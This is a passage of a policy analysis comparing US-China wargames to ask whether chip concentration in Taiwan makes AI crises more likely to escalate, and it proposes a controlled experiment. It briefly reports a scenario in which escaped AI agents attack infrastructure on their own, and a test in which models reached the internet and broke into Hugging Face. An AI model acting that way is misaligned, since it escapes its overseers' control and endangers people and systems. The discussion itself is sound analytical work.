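Relocation can't help once a short AGI crisis has begun. An emergency transfer would be fastest if a finished, empty building were already waiting for machines. The second Arizona fab was in roughly that position in October 2026, with workers already installing equipment, and it will still take at least eight months to reach volume production. An American team starting from there would wait most of a year for its first chips, allowing for the three months a wafer spends in the plant. Starting from bare ground would take about four years, based on the Texas schedule. If the machines came from working fabs in Taiwan, the world would lose their output as soon as engineers disconnected them.

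A better emergency move would be to change what existing plants make. TSMC already converts 5nm machines in Taiwan to make 3nm chips, according to UDN. The American government could order the first Arizona fab to drop its other customers and make only AI chips. That would add far less than Taiwan normally supplies and would not solve the packaging problem, but it might help within months.

Exercises can hide these delays. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising made the loss of Taiwan less damaging in the game because they expected early output from Arizona. But a plant's opening date isn't enough to tell how many chips it makes or where they go for packaging. The Arizona plant opened earlier than the facilitators had assumed, and the United States still depends on Taiwan. American players who lose TSMC in the game's 2028 may never notice that construction of replacement plants had to start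 in 2023 or 2024.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments in their games usually set policy by reacting to events, and are often too late even when they try to plan ahead. They also find that American elections disrupt long-term strategy. This is a particular problem for relocation, because a president who funds a chip factory may leave office before it opens. Such players will tend to consider relocation only after a blockade has begun.

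A facilitator could correct for this by making relocation use up one of a team's two actions immediately but provide no working plants for two turns, or about four years. Before each turn, the facilitator could announce what share of American chip supply would survive the loss of Taiwan. A team that began on turn one would have its plants on turn three, but a team that waited for a blockade on turn four would not have them until turn six, after many games have ended. Chinese players would also see the share rising. If they attacked more often just before new plants opened, that would be some evidence for the closing-window argument, at least as a description of how players think.

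### Relocating slowly and in public

Supporters of relocation can reply that a gradual, announced programme need not create a dangerous period. If Taiwan's share fell from 90% to 70% over five years, which is closer to TSMC's plans, D would fall by only 2 a year. China would lose half as much by waiting as in the timeline above. An early announcement would also give Beijing time to adjust and avoid the shock of a sudden American decision to leave Taiwan.

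Moving production more slowly puts less pressure on China in any one year, but it leaves the United States exposed for longer. With W at 60, an attack remains worthwhile until D falls to 40. That takes 15 months if D falls by 4 a year and 30 months if it falls by 2.

A better way to shorten the dangerous period is to raise the losses a war would bring while the plants are being built. Raising W from 60 to 66 would again be enough. A security guarantee like the one Lutnick mentioned would therefore help most during construction, when Taiwan still makes nearly all the chips, and much less as a reward after production has moved. Opening packaging plants before most of the new fabs would also help, because each fab would then reduce American dependence as it opened, and Beijing would not face a single deadline.

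## Whether AI crises tied to Taiwan escalate more than crises over AI alone

The case for moving fabs abroad rests partly on the belief that Taiwan makes an AI crisis more dangerous. But the United States and China could also fight over a stolen model, a cyberattack or a rush to deploy AGI, without any confrontation around Taiwan. If those crises are just as likely to end in war, new fabs in Arizona will protect the chip supply without making an AI crisis much safer. Some exercises begin at Taiwan and others begin elsewhere, but their results are hard to compare because their designers weren't trying to answer this question.

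### A scale for comparing crises

A comparison needs the same scale for every exercise. One possible scale has six steps.

| Step | What has happened between the United States and China |
|---|---|
| 0 | Talks, warnings and defensive measures |
| 1 | Sanctions, theft or sabotage that kills nobody |
| 2 | A quarantine or a large mobilisation of forces |
| 3 | A blockade, or an attack that kills people |
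| 4 | Open war between American and Chinese forces |
| 5 | Use of nuclear weapons |

An invasion of Taiwan counts as step 3 here unless American forces join the fighting. Counting every invasion as step 4 would make Taiwan crises look more escalated by definition, since a crisis over AI alone has no equivalent to an invasion.

Comparing escalation requires both the highest step reached and the number of steps climbed after the game opens. The second is a fairer measure of what the players did, because a game that opens with a quarantine is at step 2 before anyone has made a decision. Speed is the number of steps climbed per week or month of scenario time. A crisis is contained if it stops short of open war and at least one side later steps back down.

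### RAND's "Day After" exercises

Most of what outsiders know about AI crises without a Taiwan trigger comes from RAND's series of exercises on sudden AI crises. In the autumn of 2025, Girven, who works on the series, counted 52 sessions over the previous year. Each used one of nine scenarios, and together they took more than 1,400 player hours. RAND's web page about the series, *"Day After" AGI Games*, now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

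*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a format in which 10 to 16 people meet for two hours, usually as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on national security. The facilitator plays the national security adviser. All the players are on the American side, so nobody plays Beijing. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss options from their imaginary staffs and agree on advice for the president. In a second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and the players agree on new advice.

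*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises a scenario about a race to AGI that six groups played. In the first turn, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company claims to have built something that counts as AGI and asks the government for help.

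The players often recommended more investment, looser energy regulation and giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to obstruct Chinese progress or speed up American work, while those more worried about AI's dangers were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing. Players who thought the first AGI would bring a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, taken so quickly that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures.

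The published summary does not mention Taiwan or any recommendation to use force, but this is weak evidence that nobody raised either, because a summary of six long discussions leaves a lot out. American players in the scenario did consider moves that could destabilise relations with China, even though no ship had left port.

Taiwan came up in the Robot Insurgency scenario, which four groups totaling 50 players tried in 2025. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack of unknown origin hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Players said that if China was responsible, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should respond assertively to pre-empt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If an AI that had escaped human control was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They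 thought the United States could not take both approaches.

These players connected an AI crisis to Taiwan although no event involving Taiwan had triggered it, and apparently without thinking about chips. They seem to have suspected that an attack on Los Angeles might be cover for an attack on Taiwan. The designers had partly prompted this idea by telling players to assume that world politics had barely changed, and the scenario had the government considering military options. Smith and colleagues don't report how many of the four groups raised the idea.

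In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own. This removed the main reason to confront China, whatever they had just recommended. If the briefing had blamed Beijing, the same groups would have had to decide whether to mobilise around Taiwan, which would have tested escalation much better.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions of another scenario, with 119 participants. Someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI had helped to design, it causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players debated what should count as a threshold for escalation, but their highest priority was better surveillance to catch outbreaks early.

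### A model of the race without Taiwan

RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* also gives a theoretical reason to expect conflict over AI alone. It models the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if they cooperated. The payoffs below are invented. The first number in each cell is for the United States and the second is for China.

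| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 4 from sabotage and 3 from cooperation. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 from sabotage and 1 from cooperation. Sabotage is better for the United States either way, and China faces the same choice, so both sabotage and get 2, though each would get 3 if both cooperated.

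The RAND paper then adds repeated play, the option of a pre-emptive strike, and powerful new weapons that AGI might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, since two players who expect to meet again often find it easier to cooperate. The model can't show how often real governments would fight. But it produces a hostile race without including Taiwan, so anyone who thinks Taiwan makes matters worse has to explain what it adds.

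### Crises that begin at Taiwan

The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, has explored a different connection between AI and Taiwan. In *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, created by Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, players from government, the armed forces, industry and academia had to decide how to use a new AI tool in a mounting US-China crisis over Taiwan. The game ran between August 2023 and November 2024. The players use AI in the crisis rather than compete for it, so the location of the fabs hardly matters. A tool that gave bad advice or behaved unpredictably could make a Taiwan crisis worse even if every leading-edge chip came from Arizona.

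The Hoover Institution's archive entry for the game contains no results. In October 2025 Hoover held a public panel in Washington on AI and US-China crises, moderated by Jacquelyn Schneider. The speakers discussed how AI might stabilise or escalate a conflict. These expert opinions can't replace a record of what players did in the game.

Three games at CSIS come closer to a comparison because players had the same roles in each but faced a different adversary. *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War* (Harding 2025) describes senior experts acting as cabinet officials after a deadly cyberattack on the United States. None of the games was about AI. The last column shows how often players used the word "kinetic", military jargon for physical force.

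| Attacker | Crisis abroad | Attack on the United States | Certainty about the attacker | Uses of "kinetic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | New offensive in Ukraine | Power failure in winter, a few indirect deaths | Very low | 2 |
| China | Quarantine of Taiwan | Poisoned water in Chicago, thousands ill and some dead | Low | 6 |
| Iran | Renewed regional fighting | Hoover Dam destroyed, thousands dead | High | 20 |

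The players facing Iran wanted military strikes immediately. Those facing China mostly wanted a cyberattack about as severe as the one they had suffered, and some worried that hitting infrastructure in mainland China would start a war. The Taiwan game therefore fell between the calmest and the most violent. Harding does not claim to know why, since the number of deaths, the certainty about the attacker and the attacker's strength all differed between the games. She and her team want to run more games that vary each of these separately.

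In the transcript of the China game, players mentioned Taiwan 50 times and Chicago 11 times, although Americans were dying in Chicago. China's move against Taiwan also seemed to reduce doubts about who had poisoned the water, because it made the ambiguous attack look like the start of a campaign. The player acting as head of the National Security Agency was not sure that the poisoning meant war, but the one acting as White House chief of staff called it an act of war, especially in combination with events around Taiwan.

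In July 2026 CSIS ran another cyber exercise, this time with members of two U.S. House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a crisis in the summer of 2027 in which a huge Chinese military exercise effectively quarantines Taiwan. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and cargo-scheduling software, and won a target by placing three more tokens there than its opponent. In the first of three moves, the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for three to five days. It then targeted logistics software and finally the data used to decide where cargo goes.

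The agent was trying to delay American forces and had no option to fire on them. The game can show where American logistics are weak, but it provides almost no information about the risk of war.

CSIS also notes that OpenAI revealed in the same month that some of its models had found internet access during a test of their hacking skills and broken into Hugging Face, an online AI community. During a quarantine of Taiwan, an incident like that could easily look like a Chinese attack. Players in the Robot Insurgency scenario feared this kind of mistake, and players in CSIS's China game were less inclined to stop and check because of Taiwan.

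### The results side by side

The table applies the scale to exercises with enough published detail. The results for Intelligence Rising, the AI Futures Project and the blockade games come from the accounts in earlier sections.

| Group | Exercise | Starting step | Highest step reached | Scenario time | Contained? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI crisis, no Taiwan trigger | Two Moonshots, six runs | 0 | Players only gave advice | Two turns | Not tested |
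| AI crisis, no Taiwan trigger | Robot Insurgency, four runs | 3, attacker unknown | Players only gave advice, including mobilisation (step 2) | One week | The script cleared China |
| AI crisis that can reach Taiwan | Intelligence Rising, 43 games | 0 | 5 in a few games | Usually ten to fourteen years | No count published |
| AI crisis that can reach Taiwan | AI Futures Project, one player's account | Not stated | At least 3, with missile strikes on data centres | Months | No |
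| Taiwan crisis, no AGI race | CSIS blockade games in which players chose the violence, five games | 2 or higher | 4 in two games | Weeks | Three stopped short of general war |
| Taiwan crisis, no AGI race | CSIS cyber game about China, one game | 3 | Players only gave advice | One meeting | Not tested |
| Taiwan crisis, no AGI race | Red Kraken, one game | 2 | Cyber moves only | Three moves | Not tested |

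The exercises without a Taiwan trigger give no rate of war, because no Chinese team could respond. The rates from the other exercises are very imprecise. Two wars in five blockade games are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report invasions in around a third of their most recent games. If that meant five games out of 15, the range would be 12% to 62%. An invasion is also not the same as a war between the United States and China. Nuclear weapons were used in a few of their games, but they do not say whether Taiwan was involved, so those games don't help with the comparison.

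The speed of a simulated crisis depends almost entirely on the game's rules. Intelligence Rising advances two years at a time and the blockade games one week at a time, so their crises could not have unfolded at the same pace whatever the players wanted.

Comparing games that reach Taiwan with games that don't can also mislead, because players who are already hostile may be more likely to bring Taiwan into the game. Suppose half of all groups are hostile and go to war 50% of the time, while the other half are calm and go to war 10% of the time, whether or not Taiwan is involved. If 80% of the hostile groups and 20% of the calm ones bring Taiwan into the game, war breaks out in 42% of the games that involve Taiwan and 18% of the rest. Taiwan would appear to more than double the risk of war even though it had not changed any group's chance of war. Running more games of the same kind would not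 remove this problem.

### What Taiwan could add to an AI crisis

Because we can learn little from the totals, the arguments about how a crisis would unfold deserve more weight. Several of them suggest that Taiwan's involvement would make a crisis worse.

Two countries can both have powerful AI systems, but only one government can rule Taiwan. Beijing could not easily hand back the island after conquering it, whereas a government that stops a training run can restart it a month later. The United States has also spent decades encouraging Taiwan and nearby allies to expect its support, so an American president who gave way over Taiwan would make Japan doubt American promises. Slowing down an AI project would not break a promise to an ally.

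Forces around the island are also close together. Ships and aircraft can collide, and a nervous crew can fire without orders from either capital. In one of the IISS scenarios, the unexplained explosion of an aircraft carrier triggered a blockade. An accident in a data centre could also be very serious, but it is less likely to kill sailors while the other side's navy is nearby.

Leaders also find it harder to back down from military moves around Taiwan, which are visible, than from a hacking campaign, which they can abandon without admitting it existed. One player in Harding's games thought Americans would want a retaliation they could see, because nobody would know about a secret one.

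The exercises best support the idea that Taiwan could turn a cyber conflict into an armed one. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes cyber conflict as having escalated within cyberspace but not yet spilled out of it. If that pattern held, an AI crisis in which both sides mostly hacked each other might stay below open war. But around Taiwan, the two sides' armed forces already face each other. The players who thought China might have attacked Los Angeles immediately turned their attention to the Taiwan Strait.

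An AI race can also turn into armed conflict in ways that don't involve Taiwan. In the game Intelligence Rising, the side that was behind sometimes used force to stop the leader, and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that the game's developers have become more concerned about this.

### Why a Taiwan crisis might be easier to control

Officials have had many years to think about Taiwan but have very little experience with AI crises. Harding points out that conventional conflict has a common vocabulary and partly understood rules, while governments are still working out the rules for cyberattacks. In the Russia game, the player running the National Security Agency asked what a tit-for-tat response would look like in cyberspace, and the energy secretary did not know. An attacker may mean to harass rather than provoke, but the victim may read the attack as the start of a war. Both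 sides can more easily tell a coast guard inspection from a blockade, and a blockade from a missile strike.

Naval crises also tend to give leaders more time. A fleet takes days or weeks to assemble, and leaders can see it assembling by satellite, while a cyberattack can do damage without warning. The difference is smaller for retaliation. In the Russia game, players with cyber expertise told their colleagues that they had nothing ready to use against Russian infrastructure and would need weeks to prepare an attack. A cyber crisis may therefore begin with a shock and then slow down, unless frustrated leaders turn to missiles because missiles are available.

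The two governments would also have concrete terms to bargain over, such as how many fuel tankers to let through, who inspects them, how close warships may come and which arms sales to postpone, and each could check that the other was keeping its word. A bargain over AGI is harder because negotiators who can't tell what the other side has built will find it difficult to agree on what that side should give up. The players in Two Moonshots struggled to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company's claim to have reached AGI was true.

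A crisis can also end because one side gives way. Martin and colleagues warned that the economic cost of supporting Taiwan's resistance could become politically unsustainable. If Washington ended its support for that reason, the crisis would count as contained even though the people of Taiwan would lose their self-government. Anyone scoring an exercise should therefore record the terms of the settlement as well as the highest level of escalation.

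On these arguments, a crisis involving Taiwan seems to turn into open war more easily, but it may escalate more slowly. A crisis over AI alone would probably be more confusing and might start faster, but many of its moves would stay hidden and deniable. That advantage would shrink as AGI came close and a rival began to see an attack on data centres as its last chance. The exercises do not test this judgement.

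### How much the designers decide in advance

Some designers put Taiwan at the centre of their games. The CSIS games on Chinese blockades and cyberattacks all begin with pressure on the island, as does the Hoover game, so we can't learn anything about AI from the fact that players discuss Taiwan in them. Designers also limit how far players can go. CNAS (2022) designed its chip game to explore how China could gain control of Taiwan's semiconductor industry without going to war, and Martin and colleagues ruled out war in their exercise. The lack of a war in either game is therefore not evidence that such crises are easy to contain.

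In other exercises, the players bring up Taiwan themselves. Intelligence Rising lets teams choose their own moves, and Robot Insurgency begins with an attack on the United States, so designers alone are unlikely to be responsible for Taiwan's prominence. Players may still raise the subject because they have read for years about chips and a possible invasion.

Games that start late in the AI race may also understate how often crises over Taiwan would arise earlier on. The AI Futures Project's exercise began so close to superintelligence that a blockade would have been of little use to China.

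Exercises also differ in how they represent China. Intelligence Rising mostly uses Western players, RAND's format leaves China out, and CSIS had an AI agent play China. Nobody can tell from a single game how much Taiwan affected escalation, as opposed to these choices or the facilitator's rulings.

More complete records would help a lot. RAND's reports on Two Moonshots, Robot Insurgency and Viral Uplift cover 20 sessions out of hundreds in the series. They list the issues that players found important and the abilities and plans they wished they had, but not how many groups recommended each course of action. Girven promised reports on other scenarios, including Cyber Surprise, and Smith and colleagues say that RAND plans to look for trends once it has enough runs. Even a one-line record of each group's final advice, including the most forceful step it recommended, would make the sessions much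 easier to compare.

### An experiment that could settle it

Designers could run a controlled test with two versions of the same AI crisis. In one, chip production is as concentrated in Taiwan as it is today. In the other, the plants are spread over Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, the United States and Europe, and no country makes more than a quarter of the chips. Beijing's claim to the island, American policy and the military balance stay the same. Spreading the plants out works better than the earlier idea of putting them all in Japan, because the United States has a treaty obligation to defend Japan, which would change the risk of war for reasons unrelated to chips.

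The crisis should begin away from Taiwan, for example with an American company's claim that it has built AGI. Both governments need a full team, and the Chinese team should include people who have studied Chinese decision-making. The organisers would assign each group to a version at random and count every game, including those in which nobody mentions Taiwan. Random assignment avoids the problem with hostile groups because it would divide them about equally between the versions.

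Facilitators would know which version they were running, because they would have to know where the chips come from. The organisers could limit the facilitators' influence by writing down the odds for common moves before the first game and using them in both versions, so that a naval clash, for example, would have the same chance of killing sailors in each. Each facilitator should also run equal numbers of games of each version, so that an unusually warlike facilitator would affect both equally.

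Someone would first remove references to chip production from each transcript and replace place names with neutral ones. Two other people, who did not know which version of the game they were reading, would then score each game separately on the six-step scale. Afterwards, they should guess the version of each game. If they were right much more than half the time, the editing had failed to hide the version, and their expectations about Taiwan might have affected the scores.

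The number of games depends on how large a difference the organisers want to detect. Suppose the true rate of war is one third with concentrated chips and 15% with dispersed ones. For two groups of equal size, the usual formula for the number of games in each is

n = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b))]² / (a − b)²

where

- a and b are the two rates of war
- m is their average
- 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, in a test that allows for a difference in either direction
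- 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real.

With a at 0.333 and b at 0.15, m is about 0.242. The numerator is about 2.84 and the denominator about 0.0336, so n is about 85 games per version, or 170 in all. Detecting a smaller difference between a and b would require far more games.

| Rate of war, chips concentrated in Taiwan | Rate of war, chips dispersed | Games needed per version |
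|---|---|---|
| One third | 5% | 30 |
| One third | 15% | 85 |
| One third | 25% | 466 |

The last row shows why existing collections of games can't settle the argument. Even if all 43 games of Intelligence Rising had been divided fairly between the two versions, they would have been enough to detect only a very large effect. The organisers would need fewer games if they compared average scores on the six-step scale, which use more information than a record of war or no war. About 63 games per version would then be enough to detect a moderate difference of half a standard deviation.

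An experiment of this size would be demanding but not unreasonable. At Girven's reported pace of 52 sessions a year, RAND would need a little over three years to run 170 games. It has already run more sessions than that in total, though with different scenarios and no Chinese team. Using an AI agent to play Beijing, as CSIS did, would require fewer people and keep one side's behaviour more consistent. But any error in how the agent represented Beijing would affect every game, and an agent trained on real Chinese doctrine might still treat Taiwan as the place to fight in both versions. The organisers would need to run at least some games with people playing Beijing to check for these problems.

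RAND could begin with a much smaller change to Robot Insurgency. Only half the groups would hear in their first briefing that Chinese forces had started exercises around Taiwan. Everything else, including the 26 deaths in Los Angeles and the uncertainty about who was responsible, would stay the same. Notetakers would record how many players blamed China and what the players advised before they learned the truth in the second turn. This would test whether tension over Taiwan makes Americans quicker to treat an AI accident as an act of war, but it would not show whether chips matter or how Beijing would respond.
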